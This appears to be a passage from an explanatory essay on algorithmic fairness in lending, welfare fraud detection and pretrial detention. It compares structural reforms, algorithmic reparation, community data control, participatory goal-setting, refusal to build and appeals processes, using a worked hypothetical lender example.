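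Amsterdam had to choose between two ways of comparing its model's errors across groups. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, which suggests bias against the non-Dutch. But among the people it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch had been flagged wrongly, which suggests bias against the Dutch. The city chose the first comparison because it wanted to share the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. If it had refused to choose, the model would still have burdened one group more than another.

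The council answered that the city should not use the model at all. Decisions would then go back to caseworkers, whose errors are also unequal, so the city would still need a way to judge which inequalities to correct. It could use a fairness metric for this without adjusting anyone's decisions to meet it. Narayanan accepts this use, describing metrics as diagnostics rather than constraints. But the council also objected that the scrutiny was out of proportion to the fraud, and the city cannot settle that objection by comparing error rates.

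## Proposals to change the structure and not only the score

Amsterdam's Participation Council thought the city should decide whether to use a model at all before it compared the model's errors. Green proposes a method that follows this order. He calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because it covers only whether the procedure for a single decision treats people alike. His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", also covers how people came to differ before the decision and what happens to them afterwards.

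### Before and after the decision

Green's method has three steps. Reformers first ask whether a gap in the data reflects a social hierarchy, such as a racial one, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, ordinary fairness metrics are enough. Otherwise, reformers look for ways to reduce the inequality that exists before the decision or the harm to people who receive an unfavorable one. Last, they ask whether an algorithm would help.

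Green applies this to courts that jail defendants before trial because of a risk score. Better schooling, welfare and housing reduce crime, so they could narrow the racial gap in risk. Courts could also jail fewer people. Several US jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no rise in reoffending. Algorithms have a smaller role in these reforms, such as helping states clear old criminal records.

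The hypothetical two-group lender shows how changing the structure differs from changing the score. If higher wages and savings grants moved 400 people in group B from the low band to the high band, both groups would have 800 people in the high band, and the lender's existing rule would satisfy all four fairness criteria. The lender's profit would rise by 120 units, although someone else would have paid for the reform.

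The second approach reduces the harm of a wrong refusal without changing the scores. The lender wrongly refuses 80 people in group A and 240 in group B. If each of them loses $5,000 a year by renting instead of owning, group B loses $800,000 a year more than group A. A rent subsidy that cut each person's annual loss to $1,000 would reduce the difference to $160,000, but the true-positive rates would still be 90% and 60%.

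Neither reform refutes the impossibility theorem, although Green describes this approach as an escape from it. The first relies on the theorem's exception for equal base rates. The second makes the conflict between metrics matter less by reducing how much depends on the decision. Until those reforms take effect, the lender still has to decide on this month's applications, and the theorem applies to every rule it could use. Green replaces the question of which metric to satisfy with the question of which conditions to reform, which is often a better question but not one a loan officer can answer alone.

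Green concedes that the method gives no precise plan and that people will disagree about which inequalities are unjust. Officials and companies that benefit from a narrow view of fairness can answer "no" at the first step and change nothing. He therefore wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say in the answer. The evidence from detention supports one reform, but it does not show that officials who follow the three steps choose better reforms than those who don't.

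Green's book *Algorithmic Realism* (2026) proposes a wider "data science workflow" that starts from a practical problem instead of a mathematical model. It gives data scientists step-by-step guidance on using their skills for social justice.

### Making a late payment less costly

Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, turned Green's second lever into a model of lending. Each applicant has a probability π of paying on time, and the lender approves everyone above a cutoff. An approved borrower who pays on time becomes more likely to do so again, by an amount k. One who pays late becomes less likely to, by c times k. Refused applicants stay as they were. The expected change for an approved borrower is

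k × [π − c(1 − π)]

The penalty c depends on institutions outside the lender's model. A credit bureau could lower it by deducting fewer points for one missed payment, and a government could lower it by letting borrowers pause payments in a crisis.

These figures show the change, in percentage points, in each group's average chance of repaying after one round of the model for the two-group lender, with k set at one percentage point.

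| Policy | Group A | Group B | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the high band, c = 2 | +0.56 | +0.28 | 0.28 wider |
| Approve everyone, c = 2 | +0.40 | −0.20 | 0.60 wider |
| Approve everyone, c = 0.5 | +0.70 | +0.40 | 0.30 wider |
| Approve group A's high band (c = 2) and all of group B (c = 0) | +0.56 | +0.60 | 0.04 narrower |

No common cutoff narrows the gap in this example, because people who are likely to repay gain most from a loan. Zhang and Hosoi state a general version of this result for every cutoff and any case in which one group is better off throughout the range, but it can fail if the cutoff admits people whom a loan will probably harm. Suppose everyone in one group has a 50% chance of repaying, everyone in the other has a 30% chance, and c is 2. A cutoff of 40% then narrows the gap by making the first group worse off and leaving the second where it was, which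 philosophers call levelling down.

Levelling down also explains why, surprisingly, a policymaker in the simulations who cared mostly about equality did best by changing only the cutoff, which held back the better-off group. When the policymaker cared more about total welfare, lowering the penalty for the disadvantaged group alone was more often the best choice. That result partly reflects an assumption that a given effort lowers the penalty twice as much when it goes to one group instead of both.

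Zhang and Hosoi then simulated Black and white mortgage applicants in Massachusetts. When the starting penalty was high and the policymaker could cut it substantially, the best policy was to cut it for everyone. The data on race and late payments came from different sources, so Zhang and Hosoi had to estimate each applicant's risk from four features that both sources recorded. The result is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a prediction of what a real policy would do.

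Some evidence supports this approach. In the first years of the COVID-19 pandemic, many minority and low-income borrowers in the United States used programmes that let them pause mortgage payments. Research that Zhang and Hosoi cite found that the programmes reduced inequality and helped families keep some savings.

Their model leaves out the lender's losses. The last policy in the table requires 600 low-band loans, which would cost the two-group lender 1,920 units, more than five times its total profit. Even with no penalty for late payment, the gap barely closes in one round, so a government would have to pay for many rounds or improve people's finances directly.

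### Algorithmic reparation

Zhang and Hosoi's most equalising policies treat the groups differently on purpose. Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) make this a principle in *Algorithmic Reparation*, proposing that designers build algorithms to redress past and present group harms instead of treating groups alike. Designers would first identify how a history of exclusion shaped the data, then direct more resources to the people it harmed, paying attention to combinations such as race and gender. If a system could not do this, its owner should drop it.

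Their main example is Amazon's résumé screener, which learned from ten years of the company's hiring records to prefer men. A reparative version would raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and might lower scores for signs of stereotypical white masculinity. More women, trans and non-binary people would then get jobs, and later applicants would find it normal to see them in technical work.

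Raising a person's score helps less when a favorable decision carries a risk, as a loan does. If the two-group lender raised scores in group B until it approved 800 people, 240 of the 400 additional borrowers would default. If grants first made those 400 people as likely to repay as people in the high band, 40 would default. An employer that overlooked good candidates can correct its mistake by hiring them, but approving a loan does not give a family the savings it lacks.

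*Beyond Fairness* (So et al., 2022) comes closer to the second approach. It first examines how redlining affected the wealth that different racial groups built through housing. It then presents a model that estimates how much money rejected Black mortgage applicants would need to qualify for a standard loan. The model produces a budget for a reparations programme, but a government or lender still has to decide whether to pay. The paper stresses that algorithms alone cannot deliver reparations.

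Structural critics could object that raising a score, like applying a fairness metric, changes one decision and leaves the institution alone. Davis, in a later essay also called *Algorithmic reparation*, answers that technical changes should be one part, often a minor one, of community-led solutions. She also defends starting with algorithms as a tactic, because the public may reject sweeping claims for reparations. Davis and Williams, in *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026), extend the argument to law, health care, housing, education and the media, and treat algorithms as entry points for wider social change.

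Public opinion may hinder even small changes. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments on algorithms that favour historically marginalised groups. Liberals and members of racial minorities rated these algorithms about as highly as neutral ones, while conservatives and white participants rated them about as poorly as algorithms that favour the privileged. The disagreement was partly about who is marginalised.

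*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined a large set of responses to AI incidents and found that most fell short of meaningful redress. It sorted the responses into stages, from acknowledging a harm to changing the system that produced it.

### Who is owed what, and what the law allows

US law permits some race-conscious remedies, but usually only for identified discrimination. In 1989 the Supreme Court struck down a rule in Richmond, Virginia, that reserved 30% of the value of city construction contracts for minority-owned firms, because the city had not shown what discrimination it was correcting. The Court's 2023 ruling on college admissions still recognised that remedying specific, unlawful discrimination could justify the use of race.

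Ho and Xiang (2020) argued in *Affirmative Algorithms* that the contracting cases might allow developers to estimate how much past discrimination contributed to a gap and correct only that part. The two-group lender approves 400 fewer people in group B than in group A. If its records showed that its own staff had once turned away qualified applicants from group B, and that this explained 50 of the 400, it could try to justify a correction of 50 approvals.

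The other 350 might come from redlining by other institutions, low wages and parents who had no house to pass on. A legal test that requires an identifiable wrongdoer excludes much of the harm that algorithmic reparation is meant to address. Davis, Williams and Yang deliberately use "reparation" more broadly than courts do. The broader meaning fits the injustice better, but it does not help a lender defend itself against a lawsuit.

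Lending law used to give creditors more freedom to direct credit to disadvantaged groups. According to NCLC, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets creditors set up special purpose credit programmes for economically disadvantaged people or to meet special social needs. In 2022 eight federal agencies encouraged lenders to offer them. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that all eight have since withdrawn that guidance, partly because of the new federal ban on race-based criteria in programmes run by for-profit lenders.

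The change may rule out the most effective programmes. So and D'Ignazio's *Race-neutral vs race-conscious* modelled a hypothetical national programme and estimated that race-conscious lending would be two to three times as effective as existing alternatives at closing the racial gap in housing wealth. Non-profits fall outside the new ban but face other legal risks. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a grant contest for Black women business owners, holding that it probably broke a civil rights law on contracts, and the organisers later closed it.

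Evanston, Illinois, has tried to decide who is owed what through a housing programme that offers $25,000 to Black residents who lived there as adults between 1919 and 1969, and to their direct descendants. The dates match a period of housing discrimination in the city, so a recent arrival does not qualify just by being Black. The amount is a political choice, since nobody calculated each family's loss. Opponents sued in 2024 over the programme's use of race.

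The kidney transplant network had an easier task, because it knew the cause and length of each delay and could give patients back what they had lost. Few other cases meet all of these conditions. A family that could not buy a house in 1950 lost money, security and a choice of schools, and may now have dozens of descendants.

### Control over data

A compensation programme can leave the same institutions in charge of data and decisions. Indigenous data governance starts from the claim that Indigenous peoples should decide how others collect and use data about their communities, languages and lands.

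Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, has put community control of data into practice. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that about 2,500 people had recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build a speech recognition model that was 86% accurate. It has refused to sell the data, and its licence requires users to respect Māori values and benefit Māori people. A parity test would only have measured whether someone else's model worked as well for Māori speakers as for English speakers.

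A community that controls one collection of recordings does not control other recordings of its language. OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on audio from the web that included more than 1,300 hours of Māori. Te Hiku's staff criticised this as a continuation of colonisation, but their licence could not prevent it. To do so, they would need a law that recognised a community's authority over recordings its members had already made public.

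Tenants in group B could try something similar by forming a cooperative to hold their rent records. In an earlier hypothetical example, such records let the lender find 100 more good borrowers and earn another 30 units. The cooperative could demand lower interest rates in return, or a promise not to use the records for debt collection. But the lender would refuse terms that cost it more than those 30 units. Te Hiku was in a stronger position because it could build its own model.

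*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) studied a different kind of project at Tattle, an Indian organisation that develops datasets and tools to respond to online harms. The study examines what such work could repair and deliberately gives no yes-or-no answer to the question in its title. This caution is fair because a better dataset can help people deal with abuse without changing the platform where it happens.

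### Control over goals

Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics for spreading power more widely. In the first, critical technical practice, developers question their own assumptions about values and power as they build. Analysts at the two-group lender, for example, would ask why the model predicts repayment on the current loan terms and not on cheaper ones.

The second tactic is for institutions to learn from people they usually try to teach. Tenants might explain why their rent payments are missing from the records, and the lender would document the omission for later users of the data. The third is to support political communities that can contest a system, such as Data for Black Lives in the United States and the Deep Learning Indaba, a network of African researchers. This third tactic matters most for power, because a lender can listen to its tenants without acting on what they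 say.

Kasy's proposal for democratic control of objectives would give the public a binding role. Lee and colleagues (2019) showed one way to do this in *WeBuildAI*, a small trial with a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities, and the system counted each model's output as a vote on where a donation should go. The researchers found that this improved the distribution of food and participants' view of the process. However, everyone involved wanted to feed people, whereas borrowers and shareholders have more directly opposed interests, and shareholders can usually refuse to hold such a vote.

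People invited to participate in designing a system often have little control over it. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023), which reviewed published projects and interviewed practitioners, found that most projects asked people for input on limited parts of a system and rarely gave them authority over basic choices, such as whether to build the system. Amsterdam's council likewise influenced which variables the city used, but not whether the project continued. A lender's advisory panel would be similarly token if it could suggest changes to the application form but had no vote on interest rates.

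### Refusing to build

The proposals from Green and from Davis and colleagues both include the option of not building a system or of dismantling one. To use that option well, an institution has to compare the system with whatever would replace it.

If the two-group lender dropped its score and had no other way to tell applicants apart, it would expect 70% of them to repay. That is below its break-even rate of 86%, so it would stop lending, and 1,080 people who now get loans and repay them would lose access. A city that drops a fraud-detection model still pays benefits, and most applicants are spared an undeserved investigation. Refusing to use a system is therefore easier to justify when it singles people out for punishment than when it gives people something they need, unless another method works equally well.

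Refusal also needs enforcement. San Francisco banned its city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, but *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the city's police had since asked outside agencies at least five times to run searches for them. A developer's refusal has even less effect if a competitor will take the contract.

### Redesigning the organisation around the model

Narayanan wants reforms that go beyond adjusting a model but are more detailed than a choice between building one and refusing to. He proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the whole organisation that sets goals, runs the model and deals with the people it affects.

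Setting goals is difficult because an algorithm needs an explicit objective function, while officials often discover what they value only by comparing particular policies. Narayanan takes this point from a 1959 article by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. If nobody settles the goals openly, technical staff may choose whatever is easiest to program. Narayanan argues that the shift to algorithms for allocating donated organs gave more weight to maximising total benefit, with little public debate. He suggests discussing goals while building and testing models. The two-group lender could show borrowers and regulators several complete policies, with the approvals, defaults and profit each would produce, instead of asking how much they value fairness.

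The size of the budget should also be open to debate. Narayanan cites research showing that an agency can sometimes do more good by helping more people than by paying for a better model to find the neediest. Another study asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Their answers implied that no existing risk tool identifies anyone dangerous enough to justify detention before trial. An audit of racial error rates could not have produced this finding, which challenges the policy of pretrial detention itself.

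Appeals are expensive because they require staff. Suppose all 800 people the lender refuses ask for a review, and a loan officer with access to rent receipts approves 70% of those who would repay and 5% of those who would default:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future repayers approved on appeal | 56 | 168 |
| Future defaulters approved on appeal | 6 | 18 |
| True-positive rate before appeals | 90% | 60% |
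| True-positive rate after appeals | 97% | 88% |

The gap in true-positive rates falls from 30 percentage points to 9 without a separate rule for either group. The additional loans earn 80 units, so the lender profits only if each review costs less than a tenth of what the lender earns on a repaid loan. If reviews cost more, the lender has no financial reason to offer them, and a regulator would have to require them. The result also depends on the officer having better information than the model uses.

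Human discretion can make decisions worse. Narayanan cites a study in which only 10% of judges beat an algorithm's predictions when they overrode it. In Kentucky, a risk tool benefited white defendants more than Black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges elsewhere. But judges also override scores for good reasons, such as to account for a defendant's youth when the tool's designers left it out. An organisation would need to record overrides and their results to learn which staff should have more discretion.

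Narayanan also imagines software that explains decisions, handles simple corrections and refers unusual cases to a person. In August 2025 he judged that this was still some way off. AI agents have since become far more capable, which makes the idea easier to test. But an organisation could also use such software to keep applicants from reaching a person.

### Who acts and who pays

| Proposal | Who must act | Main cost | How to measure success |
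|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce inequality before the decision | Governments, schools, employers | Years of spending | Smaller gaps in base rates |
| Reduce harm after the decision | Regulators, credit bureaus, housing agencies | Subsidies or lenders' losses | Smaller losses for people refused or in arrears |
| Reparation | Legislatures, cities, and institutions with identified wrongs | Grants, lost profit and lawsuits | Share of an identified loss repaired |
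| Community control of data | Communities, with legal support | Building and running their own systems | Whether the community can refuse a use and still benefit |
| Collective control of goals | Owners or legislatures | Lost profit and slower decisions | Number of major choices that participants changed |
| Refusal | Developers, buyers, legislatures | Lost benefits of the system | Less harm than under the replacement |
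| Redesigned bureaucracy | The organisation and its regulator | Staff time | Share of errors corrected, and how quickly |

The two-group lender could open an appeals desk this year and know within a few years whether the people it approved were repaying. Reforms to wages or schooling might help group B far more, but they would take longer, and researchers would struggle to separate their effects from other changes over the same period. A government that funds only what it can measure quickly will tend to choose the appeals desk. It could reduce that bias by tracking the base rates and publishing them alongside the lender's error rates.
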